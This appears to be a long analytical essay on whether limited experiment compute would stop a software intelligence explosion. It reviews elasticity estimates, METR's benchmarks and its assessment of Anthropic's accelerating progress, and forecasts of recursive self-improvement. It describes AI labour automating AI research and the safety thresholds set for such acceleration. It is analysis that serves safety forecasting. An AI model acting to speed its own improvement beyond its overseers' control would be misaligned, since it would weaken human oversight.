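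Data on experiment compute were the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu started with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that went into each company's models, and assumed that experiments always used a third as much. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. It may be far too low, since Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate would be affected, because only the constant in the equation below would change. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

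If a company spends its research budget sensibly and the constant-elasticity formula is right, then

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *K* is experiment compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute and *σ* (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses about *σ*% more compute per employee. Each company has its own constant, so permanent differences between companies don't affect the estimate of *σ*.

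With this equation, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The 95% range, which allows for the uncertainty in their data, is roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

They then changed one assumption and counted tests near full scale, as a sceptic would, instead of compute. That adds a term for training compute, *T*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + (1 − *σ*) ln *T* + constant

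The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a range of about −0.9 to 0.7. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the result is most naturally read as a value near zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The top of the range is close to the manufacturing figure that Epoch AI used.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 nearly rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. An explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that even a fixed human staff would eventually cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, AI researchers can make up for the lack of experiments, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

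### Why one assumption reverses the answer

An invented company shows how the same history can support both answers.

| | Early year | Late year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 1 | 1 | None |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 | 10 times cheaper |
| Employees | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times more |
| Experiment compute | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 times more |
| Compute for one full-size training run | 300 | 300,000 | 1,000 times more |
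| Compute's share of spending | 50% | 91% | Higher |

The first calculation uses compute, which became ten times cheaper relative to labour. The company now uses 100 times as much of it per employee, so the elasticity of substitution is ln 100 / ln 10, or 2. Compute's share of spending rose as it got cheaper, which happens only when compute and labour are substitutes.

The next calculation counts full-size experiments. The cost of one rose from 300 to 30,000 because models grew much faster than the price of compute fell. Each experiment therefore became 100 times more expensive relative to labour, while the number of experiments per employee fell to a tenth. The elasticity is ln 10 / ln 100, or 0.5. The company spends a larger share of its money on experiments even though they became much more expensive, which suggests that it can't do without them.

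The company's behaviour is the same in both calculations. They differ on whether experiments became cheaper or more expensive, which depends on how large an experiment has to be.

### How much the estimates can support

Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments always use a third as much compute as training, which weakens their estimate based on large experiments the most. Under this assumption, every company could run exactly a third of a full-size experiment every year, so Whitfill and Wu have no information about what companies do when they can run more or fewer. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

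If *K* is always a third of *T*, the left side of the equation contains only training compute and headcount. Training compute is also on the right, so once it is controlled for, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 then means only that, for a given amount of training compute, the relative price of chips was weakly related to how many people a company employed. That could be because experiments are irreplaceable, or because companies hired as fast as they could find good people or took on sales staff for a new product.

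This also weakens one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments against the simple equation, which is that adding training compute would not change the estimate if the equation were right. Training compute is already part of the left side, so adding it would probably change the estimate even if the equation were right.

The figure of 2.58 has a different problem. It is calculated as if cheaper chips caused the whole increase in compute per employee. During the same decade, researchers discovered that models improve predictably as they get larger, which made compute more valuable at any given price. In the invented example, suppose that this discovery accounted for a tenfold increase in compute per employee and cheaper chips for the other tenfold. The elasticity would then be 1 instead of 2.

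Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data. The numbers in brackets are standard errors that include their doubts about the data.

| Data | Counting compute | Counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
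| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The middle column does not support the paper's claim that the results are similar in every case. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out complements. The figures in the right-hand column vary less, but they all depend on the same assumed ratio.

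In an earlier study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated an elasticity close to 1. They compared the performance of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 with the compute used for each model and the ability of the researchers who built it, which they predicted from publication records. Accounting for ability is an advantage over Whitfill and Wu's data, in which every employee counts the same. But the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when the elasticity is near 1, so it might miss a much lower value.

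The study is also out of date. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an efficient laboratory would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 70% in 2025, even excluding final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's study has largely replaced it because theirs covers the companies where a software intelligence explosion would probably start. However, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings of that later study inconclusive.

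### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Researchers' need for large experiments depends partly on the kind of algorithm they are looking for. Some improvements save the same proportion of compute in small and large models, so a small test is enough to find them. Others are scale-dependent, meaning the saving grows with the size of the model, and a small test might show no benefit.

Suppose that a new training method has the following efficiency compared with the old one.

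| Compute used in the run | Efficiency relative to the old method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3 |

A researcher who tried the method once, at the smallest size, would reject it. A more careful researcher would try both methods at the three smallest sizes and notice that the new method gains by a factor of about 1.6 each time the compute rises tenfold. Extending that trend gives the correct answer for the largest run, and the six tests together use less than a four-thousandth of its compute. So researchers can sometimes avoid large tests even when a method's benefit depends on scale, but they then rely on a trend that might not continue. A method can also fail at large scale for reasons that never appear in small models, such as unstable training.

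The best evidence that such algorithms matter comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025). Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the decade's known improvements in small models and found that these explained only a small part of the progress other researchers had measured. Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the work implies that pretraining became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 58-fold and 9,500-fold.

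This counts against a software intelligence explosion, even if small tests can find every useful algorithm. Part of past progress came from using the transformer in ever larger models. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing the size of its training runs, so it would lose that source of progress.

But Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of many of the other improvements they tested depended little on scale. The transformer also came out of modest experiments. The Google team that introduced it in 2017 trained the larger version in three and a half days on eight chips, which was enough to show that the design was better, but not how much better it would be in a model thousands of times larger.

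*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) listed 36 improvements to pretraining in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used to develop them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Among improvements that needed substantial compute, the amount needed doubled each year, while the compute used in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If both trends lasted five years, the compute needed for a discovery would rise 32-fold, while the compute used in the largest runs would rise at least a thousandfold.

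These figures favour the view that tests don't have to grow in proportion to the largest models. But they cover only published improvements and only the inventors' spending. Meta and DeepSeek may have spent much more confirming that other people's ideas worked in their own models.

### AI agents with a fixed budget

A controlled test avoids some of these problems because everyone gets the same task and equipment. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks such as making a program run faster or improving a small model. METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and gave AI agents the same tasks.

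The human experts evidently made better use of extra time than the AI agents did. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

The comparison is now old. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026 leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, although the models still solved few complex debugging problems. But the way the agents worked in 2024 is still informative. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made up for weaker judgement by trying more things. This works well when a test is quick and needs little compute, but it uses more experiments, and a company short of chips would need researchers who can make progress with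 fewer experiments.

One RE-Bench task comes close to testing whether small runs can replace large ones. The participant has to choose the best settings for a training run using only runs at most a fiftieth of its size. The gap between a small test and a leading model is much larger than fiftyfold, but the same kind of task could measure whether AI gets better at learning from small experiments.

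METR has since moved to longer and less tidy problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in November. METR rates a task by how long people take to do it, and in its original data the length of task AI could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

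In June, METR (2026) found a similar pattern in agents at AI companies. They could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they did much worse at strategic judgement. This matters for the elasticity because choosing which compute-heavy experiment to run is a judgement that nobody can check easily, so the skill that would save the most compute is probably among the slower ones to improve.

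The newest trial varied the quality of AI labour. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Random assignment makes this pilot better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel. But it tested only one task, improving a program's speed, where researchers can see within one short run whether a change helped. The measured time also included only active work, so the result doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished. The pilot measures the value of better thinking when tests are easy to get, while the dispute is about research where tests are hard to get.

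AI thinking also uses chips that could run experiments. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, that money would pay for about 320 chips to run experiments all day.

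### Predicting a result without running the experiment

If thought can replace experiments, a good researcher should be able to predict many of their results. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked which had performed better.

Human experts judged 48.9% of their pairs correctly, no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained for the task, with access to earlier papers, judged 64.4% of the same kind of pairs correctly and 77% of the whole test set.

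This could save a useful amount of compute. A company that tests both ideas in every pair finds one better idea for every two tests. If it tests only the idea the model prefers, it runs half as many tests and gets the better idea 77% of the time, so the same chips yield about 1.5 times as many good ideas. That is well short of the gains an intelligence explosion would need, though the model is now old and a newer one might do better.

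Ordinary language models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. The successful model had learned from 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, so it replaced new experiments partly with the results of old ones, as AlphaFold did. It would probably do worse on ideas unlike those in the earlier papers.

Another trial shows that in 2025 plausible research ideas were a poor substitute for results. Si and colleagues had found that experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. After reviewers saw the results, their ratings of the AI's ideas fell much more than their ratings of the human ones. The experiments exposed weaknesses that neither the AI nor the expert reviewers had noticed in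 advance, though a better AI might notice more of them.

### Trials that could measure the elasticity

Estimating the elasticity requires varying labour and compute together, which none of these tests does. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies do this by giving teams random amounts of each and comparing the teams' progress. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomized trials when they published their estimates. No such trial has appeared publicly.

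Cost is one obstacle to a controlled test. A basic version would need four groups of teams: one with the usual staff and chips, one with extra staff, one with extra chips, and one with both. With ten teams of four researchers in each group, three months' pay at $1 million a year per researcher would come to about $40 million, excluding the cost of the chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper methods. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster their research would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The survey would help show how much managers value each input today, but a doubling is too small a change to reveal the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling labour makes research 1.38 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.7 and 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, a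 difference no manager could reliably detect.

A hundred times the labour would give speed-ups of 3.7 and 10, but only AI labour can be varied that much in a trial. A company could give some groups of agents 100 times as much computing power for thinking as others, and also vary the number of chips each group has for experiments. The result would apply only to the agents tested. More capable agents might make better use of their experiments, so the company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation.

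Companies could also learn from their existing records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by type and over time, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with real figures. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors.

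Whoever runs such a trial would also need to test the teams' discoveries in a large model. Otherwise, a team with many researchers and few chips could seem very productive because it had found many improvements that work only in small models.

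## What the measured pace of AI companies shows

No company has published a trial that varies research labour and experiment compute separately. But in 2026 the leading AI companies unintentionally came close to running one when they added a huge amount of AI labour to their research within months. If experiments had already been the only limit on progress, the extra labour should have made little difference to its pace.

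Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

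If AI had only taken over that 26% and finished it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The limit would be lower if the 26% included work that people would not otherwise have done. Any larger speedup must therefore come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

Anthropic's engineers were also each producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The 2026 report adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the real gain in a note for METR. Kwa finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but others at METR disagree.

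Suppose that coding and the rest of a researcher's work count equally in a square-root formula, and that only the code increases. Eight times the code then makes the researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The same formula would give a productivity gain of 6.7 times, but a line of code was probably worth less by then.

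### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures all measure effort, and a company can produce 45 times as much code without building better models any sooner. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had access to Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, also interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies let it use their models.

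Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table shows how fast the index has risen since October 2025 compared with the earlier period.

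| Analysis | Rate relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval around the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method affects the estimate at least as much, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

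METR found other evidence more persuasive than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging how much the need for experiments slows research.

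METR quotes Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what limits a leading company's research would be valuable to its rivals, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about the most important evidence.

The result also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that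 the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Doubts about the index

An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the speedup it shows depends on assumptions about how difficult the questions are. Suppose a company's models score 100, 110 and 130 in three successive years. On that scale, the yearly gain doubled. If the hard questions that separate 110 from 130 are only half as far apart in difficulty as the scale assumes, the last score should be 120, and progress did not speed up. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 mainly because it tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Its models already answer most of the questions correctly, which leaves fewer questions to tell the newest models apart.

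METR warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speedup look larger than it was. For example, if the index rose by 8 points a year when a normal pace would have been 10, an increase to 16 points a year would look like a doubling, although it is only 1.6 times the normal pace.

The technology writer and investor Ramez Naam has doubted Anthropic's scale since the spring, when the company reported an unusually high score for Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, he used Claude Opus to convert the model's score to Epoch AI's public scale. The check is useful because Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its own benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to independent tests. METR's estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, gives Naam's doubt some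 support. But METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case comparing them makes Anthropic look slower than it is.

The model may also have done well because it was larger than its predecessors, according to the analysis of Mythos Preview. In that case the jump would have been temporary, and progress would have slowed again once growth in compute returned to its trend. Later evidence makes this less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but the unreleased models do not. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

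### How much of the gain came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and says its judgement is substantially uncertain. By the 80% estimate, if the overall pace of progress doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees disagree about the cause. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that some experiments never happened because coding up a single idea took a day or two, and that people now try many more with AI's help. Before AI agents arrived, then, a shortage of labour sometimes prevented experiments that the company apparently had enough chips to run. Loosemore and Goertzel had this kind of situation in mind, although the company lacked programmers' time rather than a brilliant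 idea.

The constraint seems to have moved since. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), from Barlark, a website written by an AI model, quotes a researcher METR interviewed. The researcher's team was no longer held up by code, only by "ideas & compute". Amdahl's law predicts this kind of shift.

### From faster models to faster researchers

If AI doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works out the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

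Models improve because companies find better algorithms and because they use more training compute. Only the algorithms depend on researchers. If *a* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and training compute grows at its usual rate, then

overall speed-up = (1 − *a*) + *a* × (speed-up of algorithms)

For the overall pace to double, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast if *a* is a half, and 2.5 times if *a* is two-thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

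Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula, so algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Hiring has not sped up nearly enough to sustain the new pace, so AI has to provide more and more labour to keep the pace constant. At the middle of Cotra's range, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6.25 times the labour. Because the need for labour keeps growing, Cotra thinks the current figure may be about 10. That increase implies that the next discovery takes only about 26% more research effort than it would have taken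 at the old pace.

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar calculation in the Redwood Research essay on productivity at Anthropic, but with slightly different weights:

speed-up of algorithms = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means the factor by which AI speeds up everything an employee does. Quadrupling labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, so overall progress becomes 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent.

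| Exponent of labour | Algorithms, with 4 times the labour | Overall progress, with 4 times the labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.65 times faster | 2.10 times faster | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 2.15 times faster | 1.75 times faster | 5.3 times |
| 0.50 | 2.00 times faster | 1.65 times faster | 6.3 times |
| 0.30 | 1.50 times faster | 1.35 times faster | 21 times |

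The last row matches how MiniMax and Z.ai split their research spending between staff and compute. If Anthropic's research resembles theirs, AI must have multiplied the company's labour by about 20 to double the pace of research without extra chips for experiments.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, close to the estimate of 10. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, which METR treats as very loose evidence. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, by a factor of 1.5 in METR's trial with software developers. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be 8, which fits the formulas about as well as 12 does.

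Few people had expected such an effect. When staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require an uplift roughly ten times as large. METR found that the pace had doubled within about half a year, when the reported uplift had only tripled. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast was consistent with the guess in Greenblatt's essay that the true uplift in the spring was 1.55, which gives an overall speed-up of 1.18. For the pace to double by October, the uplift would have had to rise from 1.55 to 5.3 in about six months. Either AI became more useful extremely quickly, or Greenblatt's guess was too low, or something other than labour helped.

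### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that experiment compute, as well as labour, contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute could still have grown faster. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of it, because more productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, which makes each extra chip more valuable.

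Greenblatt's formula shows how many more chips a sensible company would want. A little more compute adds progress in proportion to

0.45 × (labour / experiment compute)^0.55

If AI doubles the labour, this return rises by 46%, and the company keeps buying chips until it falls back to its old level. At a constant price, that happens when experiment compute has doubled too. So if AI multiplies the labour by some factor *K*, the company also multiplies its experiment compute by *K*, beyond its normal growth. Progress in algorithms then speeds up by

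*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain and compute for 45%, measured by their exponents. Tadepalli applies that split to the 80% that METR estimates is due to AI. This lowers AI's share to 44% and attributes the other 36 percentage points to the extra compute.

This would change Cotra's calculation considerably. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, a company needs 5.3 times the labour if its experiment compute grows at the usual rate. If compute grows along with labour, it needs only 2.5 times as much of each. The increase in AI's usefulness since the spring would then be much less surprising.

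In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed. With 2.5 times the labour and no extra experiment compute, algorithms would improve 1.66 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Anthropic's doubling would therefore overstate how much the same AI could speed up progress at a company limited to its existing chips.

The weakest part of the objection is its assumption about price. A company that needs more chips for research must buy them in a tight market or divert them from training and from serving customers. Judging by Anthropic's spending in 2025, turning away every customer would have increased its research compute by only two-thirds. Multiplying that compute by 2.5 on top of its normal growth would have required a lot of new hardware.

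Tadepalli admits that AI would get more of the credit if the price of chips rose steeply as a company bought more. According to Barlark, AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold each time the company doubles its compute. Tadepalli finds it implausible that a leading company would take more than a year to move its chips to their best use, since allocating compute is among the decisions such companies care about most.

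Anthropic could answer the question by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in each month of the last two years. It has proposed reporting how AI companies allocate compute, but it dropped a planned check of how it divides its own compute between capabilities and safety research when METR was halfway through the work. That check concerned a different split of compute, and METR had not reached any conclusion, so the cancellation isn't evidence for either side. Tadepalli has shown what a sensible company would have done, but the monthly figures are needed to establish whether Anthropic did it.

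METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made them more useful, neither the additional labour nor the additional experiments would have existed without AI. Counting the compute this way is reasonable for explaining what caused the acceleration, but wrong for predicting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

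### A ceiling further up

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Experiment compute matters for the second link, because extra labour adds little to the total effort without enough chips to test new ideas.

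Davidson's view of the first link changed most. About two years' worth of normal progress on the index seems to have produced far more extra labour than Davidson expected. On the middle link, the result counts against the most extreme bottleneck view, that more labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but not against a more moderate view, that a fixed supply of compute would stop progress from exceeding several times today's pace.

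The constant-elasticity formula shows why. The table below gives the labour needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, assuming equal weights for labour and experiment compute.

| ρ | Elasticity | Labour needed for 2.5 times the pace | Pace with 100 times the labour | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 times | 10 times | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.7 times | 6 times | 32 |
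| −0.4 | 0.71 | 11 times | 3.9 times | about 6 |
| −1 | 0.50 | impossible | 2 times | 2 |

METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the bottom row if AI labour was the cause. It fits the other three rows about equally well. Nobody can measure Anthropic's uplift precisely enough to tell 6.3 from 11, though the staff's figure of 12 would be slight evidence for the row with a ceiling of about 6. The three rows differ greatly only once labour has grown a hundredfold or more.

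If Tadepalli is right, even the bottom row remains possible, because with 2.5 times the labour and 2.5 times the experiment compute, research goes 2.5 times as fast at any elasticity. Davidson's conclusion against the extreme view therefore depends on how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew, and he allows that it may have grown as much as labour.

Davidson adds another reservation about scale-dependent algorithms. METR observed a company whose training runs kept growing, so METR's findings don't show how much progress a company with a fixed stock of chips would lose. METR did not find a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, which Davidson thinks is slight evidence against this worry, but METR was not confident and the details are missing.

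The third link runs from effort to better models. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI, and better models may have become easier to build. Considering all three links, Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before but far from inevitable. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

Cotra is more alarmed. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the gains to compound, but a year of data from one company isn't enough to show that they do. The acceleration of a company in the third row of the table would have looked just as impressive in October 2026, yet its pace would rise from 2.5 to only 3.9 times as its labour grew from 11 to 100 times the original amount.

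Nathan Lambert, who has led the training of open language models, expects the gains to compound poorly. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI models are now central to building new ones. But he argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow, that adding parallel agents brings diminishing returns, and that people still have to decide who gets the limited supply of chips. The first point fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. That may change soon, since Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw early signs of AI doing such work.

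Naam had already made a more mathematical case against compounding in *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye* (2014). He argued that designing a mind becomes disproportionately harder as the mind becomes more intelligent. If a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design, and an AI's speed at design work is proportional to its intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. The process then slows down, although every generation is more capable than the one before. This corresponds to a return to research below 1 in the later economic models. Anthropic's acceleration suggests that difficulty has not grown faster than the available effort so far. But the company was also adding people and chips, so its acceleration doesn't refute an argument about AI improving itself unaided.

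### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, the month it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and more investment by the organization.

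If AI has greatly increased the labour available to DeepMind too, the lack of a speed-up there is the best evidence for the sceptics in 2026. DeepMind would have gained far more programming effort without making faster progress, as one would expect if experiments or human judgement were limiting it.

In an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. An executive's remark is much weaker evidence than an index, and this one doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI can help a company release models more often without making each year's improvement any larger. It can also be a major cause of progress that continues at the old pace. If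 ideas are getting harder to find, DeepMind might have slowed down without AI.

### Why the two companies' findings may differ

DeepMind may have automated less of its research. Only about 12% of its code changes needed no human contribution, while Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. The percentages measure different things, since a person can steer a change that an AI system wrote, and Anthropic's figure also counts work that people supervised. But both companies still seem to have depended heavily on people, so a moderate difference in how they used AI could have had a noticeable effect.

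A modest acceleration is also easy to miss. If DeepMind's pace had risen by 30% six months before its report, its newest model would have been less than two months ahead of the old trend, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good result. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an analyst who preferred a different method could have described the company's pace as nearly steady.

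Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, so the disagreement is partly about the cause. DeepMind attributed the high score to compute and investment, whereas METR ruled out training compute and attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. DeepMind may have depended more on compute than Anthropic did. But Tadepalli argues that AI makes additional experiments more worthwhile. If so, a company that uses AI to run more experiments on more chips could reasonably credit either AI or compute, and two companies with the same experience might publish opposite explanations.

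The measured pace also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are counted, and METR dated those from the day most employees could use them, which can be months before release. An index based mainly on released models would show a recent change late, and the newest models are the ones built with the most AI labour.

Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If so, some of its acceleration was a return to normal, and a company that had been progressing normally would have had less room to speed up. This would explain the contrast even if AI was equally useful to both companies.

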